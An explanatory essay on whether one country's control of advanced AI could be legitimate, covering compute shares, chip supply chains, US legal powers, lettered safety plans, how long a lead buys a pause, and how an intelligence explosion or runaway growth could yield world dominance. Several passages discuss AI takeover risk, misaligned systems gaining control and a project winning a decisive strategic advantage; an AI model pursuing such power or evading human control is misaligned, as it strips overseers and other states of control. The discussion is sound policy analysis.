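# Control of advanced AI by a single country, and whether it can be legitimate

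## What would it mean for one country to control advanced AI?

Single-country supervision of advanced AI is an arrangement in which one state, through its law and officials, has final authority over the most capable AI systems, whether companies or the state itself builds them. The question is current because a handful of companies, most of them American, build the leading systems. Some writers on AI governance argue that one country should supervise the first systems that far surpass people while those systems mature, with wider governance to follow. Critics ask what right that country would have to decide for everyone else. Whether AI is "in" a country or "under" a government depends on at least four separate facts, which both camps tend to treat as one. Some of these facts can be true of a state when others are not.

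Much of the argument concerns AI more advanced than the systems now on sale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people, and more cheaply. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that superintelligence remains hypothetical. Many leaders of the top AI companies think it could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably as developers add size, data and computing power, but other researchers doubt this. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. If one happened, a lead of a few months might grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals combined.

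A country would control advanced AI through compute, model weights and model specifications. Compute is the computing power, chiefly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the file containing the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model over the internet, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A model specification is a document that sets out how a model should behave and whose instructions it should follow. Developers train the model to follow it, with imperfect results.

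### Four kinds of control

The most visible kind of control comes from location. A state can send police into a data centre on its territory or cut off the electricity. International law also recognises a state's jurisdiction over conduct inside its borders, which is known as the territorial principle.

Incorporation refers to where the developer, or the company that runs the data centre, is legally registered. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that a state may also assert jurisdiction over what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data on request, wherever it is stored. A company and its parent can also have different nationalities. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind is registered in Britain but has an American parent, and one reader of an essay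 by the research group Forethought suggested that Britain could take it over as a last resort.

Command is the power of particular officials to give a developer orders that it will obey, as the US government sought to do with an order against Anthropic in June 2026. Location and incorporation give a state grounds for command but do not guarantee it. Several governments may claim the same data centre, and which of them prevails depends on enforcement power, company cooperation and existing agreements, according to Richardson and colleagues. Liu and Turobov (2026) argue in *AI supply chain country report* that, across the industry, neither the location of a company's headquarters nor its site of production establishes government control.

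Controlling training means deciding what the model will and won't do. At present, a company's own staff mostly decide this when they write the model's specification. Forethought expects American companies to host the first superintelligence in American data centres, under American jurisdiction, but thinks other countries could still bargain over its design and press for a system that refuses to help anyone crush them. A government could therefore host the data centres, have the company incorporated under its laws and be in command, yet find that the model refuses some of its instructions.

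### A data centre in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI, an American company, is preparing to use a one-gigawatt computing cluster called Stargate UAE. According to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an announcement on the Emirati president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, the Emirati company G42 builds the site, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies the chips. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a directory entry by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. The site was still under construction in November 2026. Epoch projects that by early 2028 it will have the computing power of about two million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip.

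The United Arab Emirates hosts Stargate UAE, while OpenAI and Oracle, though not G42, are incorporated in the United States. Command is split between the two countries. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that the partners developed the deal in close coordination with the US government. The wider campus reserves its compute for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), and both governments agreed to tighten checks on customers. Reported export agreements allow G42 or Oracle, or both, to buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The US government can put pressure on the site by withholding the next shipment, but it would have a much harder time retrieving chips already there. OpenAI keeps control of training, and its staff decide how the model should behave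 wherever the chips are.

Location also matters because a data centre can be attacked regardless of who has jurisdiction over it. In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and a month later Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a target. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relays a Reuters report that planners now want to replace the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, some perhaps underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan.

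A country can also decide how a model is trained without controlling most of the other things the model depends on, such as chips and cloud services. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes American chips and cloud services as a platform on which Chinese models spread.

American companies run many data centres abroad, and Abu Dhabi is an unusually large example. Richardson and colleagues catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value, and 56% among projects with reported AI uses. The figures are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total, and there is little public information on China. Still, they show that a country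 can pay for a data centre on its own territory while a foreign government has a legal claim on the company that runs it. American vendors now sell "sovereign" packages to ease that worry. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these packages give countries more local control over infrastructure and data, but often change the form of their dependence without ending it.

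### Who has the compute

The most widely used estimate is that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives those figures, plus 5% for the European Union, and says that the United States "controls" its share. However, the source it cites measures only where the compute is located. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States contained about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large clusters of AI chips. The data also cover only part of the world's AI compute. A chart in the blueprint shows about 1.4 million H100-equivalents for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 together, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts global capacity at 17.1 million.

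An October 2026 update in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and Chinese domestic production to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The earlier estimate of 75% for the United States used too different a method for the change to be read as a trend, but both estimates show a very large American lead.

Measuring ownership gives a similar number. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The American share must be higher, because that count omits every other American owner, including SpaceX, whose Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI also cautions in *AI Chip Owners* that most leading developers do not own the chips they train on.

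China's share of compute is the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for verified Chinese computing systems as lower bounds, since China's infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and its median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Epoch AI also notes that American export rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips in other countries, with some restrictions on users and uses. A tally by location counts that compute toward the host country. China's own production does little to close the gap so far. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

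Most other states have little or no computing power for AI. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that Oxford researchers found AI chips in public cloud data centres in only 33 countries, and equipment fit for training models in 24.

### The chip supply chain

American companies design most of the leading AI chips but do not make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all leading AI chips, according to Stanford HAI. TSMC depends on ASML in the Netherlands, the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that a lack of foreign memory alone could cause Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

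Scarcity makes these positions more valuable. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, judged in May that chip production had come to limit how fast anyone could build AI compute, and argued that this gives the United States greater leverage. The shortage should also strengthen Taiwan and the Netherlands, where the scarce steps take place. The United States can partly counter this because it claims legal authority over many foreign-made chips and machines that contain or rely on American technology. A Taiwanese factory may therefore need an American licence to serve a Chinese customer. Here too, a country's control extends beyond its own territory, but only as far as the companies and governments involved comply.

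No country is free of choke points in the AI supply chain. Brookings (2026) finds concentrated ones in areas ranging from minerals and energy to data and talent. Liu and Turobov divide the chain into 137 elements and find American and Chinese firms across most or all of its layers, with other countries in narrower niches. Taiwan is the point of greatest shared exposure, but the exposure is unequal. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in chip supply.

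### The developers and the Chinese lag

According to Segal, the American companies Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the main sources of AI innovation. Their strongest challengers are Chinese, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

The gap in quality is much smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, identified when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

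Three months is a fair summary of the lag, but the figure depends on how it is measured. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has grown since only because time has passed. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) records that Moonshot began selling access on 23 October, and counting to that date gives 52 days. It also quotes scores from a different index, which put Kimi ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have already seen.

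All of these figures leave out unreleased models, which matter most to the question of who controls the most advanced AI. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The comparison also omits Chinese models whose makers keep the weights closed, and it doesn't account for how many copies of a model each country can run. The compute shares roughly imply that one country can run many times more copies than the other, which would put the two in very different positions even if their models were equally good. The significance of a lag also depends on the pace of progress. A rival can close a three-month gap when progress is ordinary, but might not be able to in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

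### What a government can order

A state has several legal powers over a leading AI developer on its soil, and the American versions matter most at present. Export controls let the government forbid or license transfers of goods or technology to foreign countries or persons, and the United States has used them since 2022 to keep the most advanced AI chips from China. Emergency production powers, chiefly the Defense Production Act of 1950, let the president require companies to accept defence-related orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Classification lets officials restrict information to people with clearance, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets them impose secrecy on private inventors who apply for patents. The government can also use procurement to reward or punish a developer, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute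 over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

These powers have gaps. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that smugglers have diverted hundreds of thousands of chips despite the export rules, and no statute can recall a model's weights once people abroad have downloaded them. The powers also provide some of the four kinds of control more than others. Officials can use export rules to control where chips may go, production powers to set whose orders a company fills first, and classification to limit who may know what, but none of the three was written to let them dictate a model's specification. Procurement comes closest, because a customer as large as the Pentagon can ask for a model with different rules and buy elsewhere if the developer refuses.

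## Why would anyone want early supervision to happen in one country?

The American government already has some of the powers that single-country supervision would need, and some writers want it to go much further. Their proposals, most of them American, have no founding text but share the idea that the first superintelligent systems will be dangerous and that a state well ahead of its rivals can take the time to handle them carefully. The proposals differ on how much the government should run and whether the arrangement should ever end.

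### The main versions

The best-known version of this argument is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI. He argued that superintelligence would decide the military balance, that the United States had to build it before China did, and that the laboratories needed much tighter security. He also proposed something close to temporary custody. He thought that once it was clear the United States would win, it should offer China and other adversaries a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous systems. However, the proposal set no date for this offer, and the rules would still depend on American power.

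In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, named after the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year studying how such a programme could work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and laboratory staff. They proposed building a new data centre with security designed in from the start and disrupting similar projects abroad. They hope for a "possibly permanent" American advantage rather than temporary custody. They expect economic benefits worldwide, but their plan for releasing the technology focuses on getting it to ordinary Americans.

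Two writers use a set of lettered plans to state the idea of a temporary lead more precisely. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks the plans by how much political will they need. Marsh defines them similarly in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Both are mainly concerned with misalignment, in which an AI system has goals its developers did not intend. Alignment research is the attempt to prevent this.

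| Plan | Who decides, according to Marsh | Time for safety work, according to Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China, chiefly, agree to slow down and check on each other | 10 years |
| B | The US government builds a lead of at least a year without a strong international agreement, then spends it on alignment research | 1 to 3 years |
| C | One or more companies with some concern about alignment lead the race, with limited government involvement | 2 to 9 months |
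| D | Companies race, and a handful of worried employees work on the risks | A small team with limited compute |

Under Plan B, a single country supervises AI development and is meant to use up its lead over other countries. But the people who define the plan regard it as second best. Marsh thinks Plan A would at least halve the risk of catastrophe compared with Plan B. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, the fifth plan, which assumes the least political will.

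Marsh also called Plan B "burn the lead", but the labels have since changed. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In that scenario, "Burn the Lead" is Plan C and Plan B is "Fight China". The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes "Fight China" as gaining time by sabotaging other efforts.

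By late 2026 the US government had come to treat AI as a race, but it had not merged the companies into a single programme. RealClearWorld's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) notes that the Trump administration titled its July 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race" and treated AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces that framing to technology companies, which promoted it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, sometimes to argue against safety regulation. Zvi judged in July that the country was mostly still on Plan D, despite the government's unexpected response to Anthropic's Mythos model. The government has also lifted a ban on selling China Nvidia's H200, an older but powerful chip, which is hard to reconcile with trying to protect a lead.

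### Spending a lead on safety

The central argument is that making a superintelligent system safe takes time, and a developer with a rival close behind probably won't stop to take that time, because it would be overtaken. On this view, a country should build a lead long enough that it can stop at the critical moment without losing its place. Aschenbrenner calls this being able to "cash in" parts of the lead. His examples are a six-month delay in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and moving a large share of compute from improving the AI to aligning it.

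The size of a country's lead limits how long it can stop or slow AI development before a rival catches up. A country that is 12 months ahead can stop for at most 12 months. If it continues at half speed instead, its lead lasts 24 months, but it still gives up 12 months of progress over that time.

The rival's pace may change, though. If the lead is L months and the rival moves at r times its earlier speed, the leader can pause for L/r months before the rival catches up. If the rival steals a working copy of the newest weights, the lead that made the pause possible ends that day.

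| What the rival does | Longest pause with a 12-month lead | Longest pause with a 3-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its pace | 12 months | 3 months |
| Speeds up by half | 8 months | 2 months |
| Doubles its speed | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| Steals the newest weights after 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |

These are upper limits, because a government that wants to be ahead when the pause ends can't use up its whole lead, and it has to guess how capable the rival's unreleased models are. But a rival that stole the weights would still have fewer chips to run them on, so the leader would keep some advantage.

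Marsh's Plan B requires a lead of at least a year. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models, once 12 to 14 months by some estimates, has narrowed to two or three, even as the United States tightened export controls. Raschka's comparison in December 2026 also found a gap of about three months. That is within Greenblatt's range for Plan C, and not far above the two-month lead that Aschenbrenner said would leave no margin for safety. On these figures, a government that chose Plan B today would first have to lengthen the lead.

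The American lead could still be longer than it looks. The forum essay *China won’t win the AI race but would it be much worse* (2026) suggests that Chinese laboratories may stay close to the frontier by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, they would slow down whenever the Americans stopped releasing models. If they slowed to half speed, a 3-month lead would become a 6-month one. China's shortage of chips might also matter more once AI systems did most of the research. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them under the relevant conditions.

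Whoever has a lead is not obliged to use it to pause. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month halt on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to the same forum essay, the laboratories ignored it, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train a system unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. Supporters of Plan B can answer that these are companies under commercial pressure, and that the plan takes the decision away from them. Yet a government that had worked hard for years to get ahead might be just as reluctant to stop. The lead argument is about a long pause, since smaller precautions don't need a long lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would reduce the lead too little to matter.

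The first country to reach AGI would also have to deal with losing its lead. Gwern, in *Winning arms races*, asks what good it does to reach AGI a year or two early and then stand by while others catch up. The first success would show all other countries that AGI is possible and give them a reason to hurry. A former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team argues in *Contain and verify the endgame of US-China AI competition* that even a winner that built its system safely would have to contain its rivals or verify what they were doing.

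Marsh lists the ways out of Plan B and likes none of them:

- The United States could use its advantage to impose its will on China and everyone else.
- It could hand control early to superhuman AI systems that might be misaligned.
- China could see either of these coming and escalate, perhaps to war.
- The two countries could make a deal late, after years of hostile chip production had made it harder to verify.

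Aschenbrenner's answer is the deal he would offer from a position of strength. The deal is weakest in its promise of non-interference, because the country making that promise would by then be strong enough to break it with few consequences. A safety pause could still be worthwhile if the alignment research succeeded and others were convinced to adopt the results, because the knowledge gained during the lead would remain useful after the rival caught up.

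### One perimeter and one chain of command

Harris and Harris start from the point that a lead is worth little if someone can steal it. They believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and conclude that until someone secures the laboratories "there is no lead for us to lose". One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab. National security professionals told them that when an American laboratory gets close to superintelligence, Chinese agencies could notice, copy what they need, and then sabotage the laboratory deniably while Chinese companies finish the work. The argument is that a private company cannot hold off a determined state, so the government should put the model weights, chips and staff inside one defended perimeter.

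Much of the evidence for this comes from anonymous interviews, so outsiders cannot easily judge how bad the leaks are. It is still reasonable to expect fewer leaks from one well-guarded site than from several loosely guarded ones, because a spy would have fewer openings. But a single successful spy at that site could reach everything. Harris and Harris concede that American data centres rely on Chinese components and Taiwanese chips, and that moving this production to the United States would take years. They also count the many Chinese nationals on laboratory staffs as a risk.

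The need for security does not by itself require supervision to happen in one country. Washington could impose the same standards on several companies, and allies could guard their own sites to a common standard. Each extra country does add officials and engineers whom a rival might recruit, but governments already accept that risk when they share military secrets with allies.

Speed is the main reason for wanting a single chain of command. If AI systems were improving from week to week, the people in charge might have only days to decide whether to shut one down. A president can give an order in that time, but a board of governments might not have met yet. Harris and Harris want something like the chain of command for nuclear weapons, with safeguards so that no one person or group could use superintelligence unchecked.

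However, slow agreement is a problem only for decisions that require agreement. Several governments could settle in advance that any one of them may halt a training run, but that restarting it takes a joint decision. This might stop a dangerous system sooner than a president would, because more people could order the halt. The rule would work badly when governments need to do something quickly rather than stop something, such as when they must defend against an attack by another country's AI. It would also let a government halt the work for selfish reasons.

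A country also already has courts and a legislature with long experience of real disputes, while a new world body would have to earn its authority during a crisis. Marsh thinks Congress is well suited to overseeing AGI because its members have varied skills and values and it changes less abruptly than the executive branch. He proposes a joint committee of both houses that could compel testimony from company leaders and handle classified information.

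Still, experience with other matters may not carry over to AI. Marsh estimates that in 2025 only a handful of people in all three branches of government understood what was going on in AI. Harris and Harris concede that the traditional checks and balances were not designed for superintelligence. Expert staff could be in place within a few years, and hiring them would be much easier than founding a new institution. The argument from checks and balances is harder to reconcile with the argument about speed. The president can act within days, but court cases, congressional hearings and elections take months or years. Secrecy makes the mismatch worse, since judges and legislators cannot check decisions they don't know about. A government could narrow the gap by giving a few legislators constant access, though this would somewhat weaken the secrecy that the perimeter is meant to provide.

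### American or Chinese custody

People who argue that a democracy would be a safer custodian than an autocracy usually have the United States and China in mind. Aschenbrenner mainly fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence would be permanent. Past dictatorships ended, often because soldiers or citizens turned on the ruler, but a dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with obedient machines and detect disloyalty almost perfectly. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he prefers a system that can experiment and correct its mistakes. Anthropic, which is itself competing to build advanced AI, argued in 2026 that democracies must lead because authoritarian governments would otherwise set the rules for AI and use the best models for repression.

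Someone who was neither American nor Chinese opened the forum discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* by asking whether anyone had ever justified this assumption. (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, and USG is the US government.) Several replies discussed how each country would build AI rather than how moral its leaders were. The United States has a freer press, independent courts and elections, so reckless decisions there are more likely to become public and be reversed. It also has more researchers studying how superintelligence might go wrong. Sceptics pointed to rising inequality in the United States, its current leaders, and how little the top laboratories publish in any country. One participant noted that Chinese experts do discuss AI safety, sometimes including the risk of human extinction.

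The 2026 forum essay goes further and argues that Chinese custody might not be much worse. Its author, a citizen of a US ally, reasons that a party obsessed with staying in power has a selfish motive to keep AI systems under control. Beijing has refused H200 chips, and Chinese courts have protected workers from replacement by AI, which the essay takes as signs that Beijing will put other priorities ahead of speed. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, and the highest estimate the author found for Chinese government funding was $56 billion. The author also looked for evidence that training models to follow state censorship makes them better at deceiving people, and found none.

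These are weak indicators of how either state would behave with superintelligence in sight. Refusing foreign chips could reflect a plan to build a domestic chip industry just as easily as caution, and low investment may reflect a shortage of money or chips. The biggest difficulty, as the essay acknowledges, is that officials in authoritarian systems often hide bad news. A worried American engineer can go to the press, while a Chinese engineer would have to report upwards and hope that the party wanted to listen. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* concludes that some common objections to the party are less decisive in the long run, but it does so from a largely utilitarian standpoint, which judges outcomes by welfare. It accepts that the picture looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake.

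In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery sees no basis for the idea that a China with advanced AI would overthrow Western governments. He describes an alternative in which China uses AI to prevent the West from overthrowing it. If he is right, a Chinese lead in AI would be less dangerous to foreigners than Aschenbrenner supposes, though it might still entrench the Communist Party at home.

On balance, the American advantage seems real, and it is mostly the ability to notice mistakes and change course. The advantage is fragile because it depends on openness, much of which a classified project behind a single perimeter would remove. An engineer inside the project could no longer just call a newspaper, and voters could not punish a decision they had never heard of. The comparison between the United States and China is also somewhat artificial. One participant in the forum discussion observed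 that the choice is more often between both countries having AGI six to twelve months apart and both having it three to six months apart, and rarely between AGI in the United States and AGI in China.

Even a clear preference for democracy doesn't single out one country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends a coalition of democracies that would work together across the AI supply chain and keep the technology centred in the democratic world. Aschenbrenner himself writes of an American-led alliance. Anyone who goes from "democracies should lead" to "the United States should have the final say" needs to add the arguments about security and speed, or show that a wider arrangement could not be ready in time.

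### Could anything broader be ready in time?

Many supporters of a national project would probably prefer a sound international agreement if they thought they could get one. They argue that superintelligence may arrive within a few years, that no trustworthy agreement can be in force by then, and that supervision by one country is better than none.

Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few more would have gained little. But a lead of a few months in AI might be decisive, so a country could gain enormously by cheating even briefly. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) doubts China's good faith more generally. It argues that China has accepted the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, and that an AI agreement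 would therefore bind the United States more tightly than China.

*AI 2040* contains the most detailed reply, an alternative to single-country control that is supposed to work even if both sides try to cheat. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side could inspect. *AI 2040* estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips through customer records and the size of large data centres. It calculates that a country that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them. China would have a reason to sign because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Other countries would join in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share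 of the wealth, but they would have something less than a real vote, so control would rest mostly with the United States and China.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that technical feasibility is only part of the question. He points out that the scenario's individual authors gave Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their own analysis put the chance of the deal collapsing or suffering serious damage within ten years at about 48%. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, was slightly more hopeful in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), giving Plan A a 5–20% chance, but he put the chance of catastrophe at about 15% even if it went ahead.

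Those odds support the pessimists about treaties, but they are weaker support for a national project, because Plan B also needs a great deal of political will. Marsh expected Plans C and D, in which the companies keep most of the control, to be more likely than either A or B. Both a treaty and a national project are unlikely, so the fair question is which is worth more effort. The answer depends partly on how soon superintelligence arrives. If it is decades away, governments have time to build something broader, and there is little case for emergency custody by one country.

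Pursuing one plan also changes the chances of the other. Marsh thinks a stronger American position could push China towards a deal, because losing the race would look worse to Beijing. But it could equally persuade Washington that it doesn't need a deal. He is unsure which effect would be stronger, so he won't say whether export controls do more good than harm. He is more confident that delay is a risk, because inspectors may lose the ability to check an agreement as China makes more of its own chips and the number of chips in the world grows each year.

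## How could a national lead become power over everyone else?

Supporters of Plan B value a national lead because it would allow more time for safety work. The same lead could let the leading country decide what happens to every other state. Whether the lead gives it that much power depends mainly on how far AI can speed up its own improvement and how long the country can stop others from copying its AI.

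### How a project could end up governing the world

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short work-in-progress note, starts its argument with whoever builds AGI first, which it calls "the project". This could be a company, a government or a group of governments.

The project has to decide whom its AI obeys. Assuming developers can make the AI follow a model specification, somebody must write that document, interpret it where it is unclear and revise it later. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board. The board would then control the AGI and the later systems the project builds.

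A large enough intelligence explosion would soon take the project from AGI to superintelligence and put it far ahead of everyone else. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". Forethought suggests that the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. It admits that this is speculative, and that other countries might still stop the project if they acted quickly.

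From then on, the project decides what happens to other states, whether or not it wanted that role. It could publish its model weights, hand them to political leaders, or leave other countries alone, but each of these would be its own choice.

"World government" is a loose name for power over every other state, because being able to overrule other states is different from running their courts and schools. A state also may not use all the power it has. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made this point in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He noted that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons during the few years when it was the only country that had them, and that Vietnam and the Taliban both defeated the United States despite its far better technology.

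Forethought names three conditions that make the outcome more likely:

- **Speed:** AI improves very quickly.
- **Scale:** The rapid progress continues for a long time, so the resulting systems are much more capable.
- **Concentration:** The project can do most of this without relying on anyone outside it.

Nobody knows how far an intelligence explosion would meet these conditions. Forethought claims only that the evidence does not rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated.

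According to the paper, a company is less likely than a government to end up in this position. A company's government has far more hard power than the company does, and can monitor it and take it over if it becomes too strong. A government project has no such authority above it. Other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for chipmaking, but they would face a state with its own army. Under single-country supervision, the body best placed to restrain the project is therefore on the project's side.

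A country could turn a lead in AI into power over all others in several ways. It could reach superintelligence first and keep others from following. It could outproduce everyone else, perhaps without threatening anybody. Or it could gain the military means to disarm its rivals.

### Whether AI research can widen a lead

The technological route depends on AI systems that make AI research faster. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

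More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues describe this trade-off with *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1 after AI takes over all the research, progress gradually fades. If it is above 1, each improvement adds enough research capacity to make the next one come sooner. Estimates from three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, though these are very uncertain. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. A rival three months behind would then lack advances that take two and a half years at today's pace.

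Present AI does not seem to have reached that point. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without any increase in staff or computing power. Their condition is:

return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1 and the effect of better algorithms at about 6.5. For acceleration to sustain itself, the remaining term must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained about 16 points. That is roughly 9% per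 point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate was very likely too high. But the 9% is an average, and the gain per point rose over the period, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

A shortage of computing power for experiments could also slow progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In their main model, research labour can largely replace computing power, so a shortage would not prevent an intelligence explosion. But a shortage might prevent one if progress requires experiments as large as the biggest training runs. Chan and colleagues think the available data can't settle this. A shortage would slow the leader, but it would be worse for rivals with fewer chips, so it is a weak reason to expect them to catch up.

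The acceleration may also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues expect it sooner in work that a computer can easily check, such as software and mathematics, than in messier fields. A country might then gain a large advantage in cyber operations well before it had one in manufacturing.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The economic route can be shown with a simple illustration, which is not a forecast. Suppose a country has 25% of world output, about the American share, and doubles its output every year while the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. If world output starts at 100, then after five years:

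- the country produces 25 × 2⁵ = 800
- everyone else produces 75 × 1.03⁵ ≈ 87
- the country's share is 800 ÷ 887, or about 90%

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast an economy with AGI could grow, using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from each other. Today there is little point in building far more factories, because nobody would be available to work in them. Robots run by AGI would remove that limit, and the economy could put most of its output into more machines. Binder finds that physical output could then double roughly every year with 2017 production methods, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

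The table covers different doubling times and cases where the technology spreads. In the last three rows, the rest of the world grows by 3% a year at first, then also starts doubling every year.

| Leader's doubling time | When others reach the same growth rate | Leader's share after 5 years | Leader's share after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Never | 90% | 99.6% |
| 20 months | Never | 70% | 94% |
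| 2 years | Never | 62% | 89% |
| 4 years | Never | 41% | 58% |
| 1 year | After 2 years | 56% | 56% |
| 1 year | After 1 year | 39% | 39% |
| 1 year | After 3 months | 28% | 28% |

Slower growth mostly delays the leader's dominance, but the spread of technology can prevent it, because the leader's share stops rising once other countries grow just as fast.

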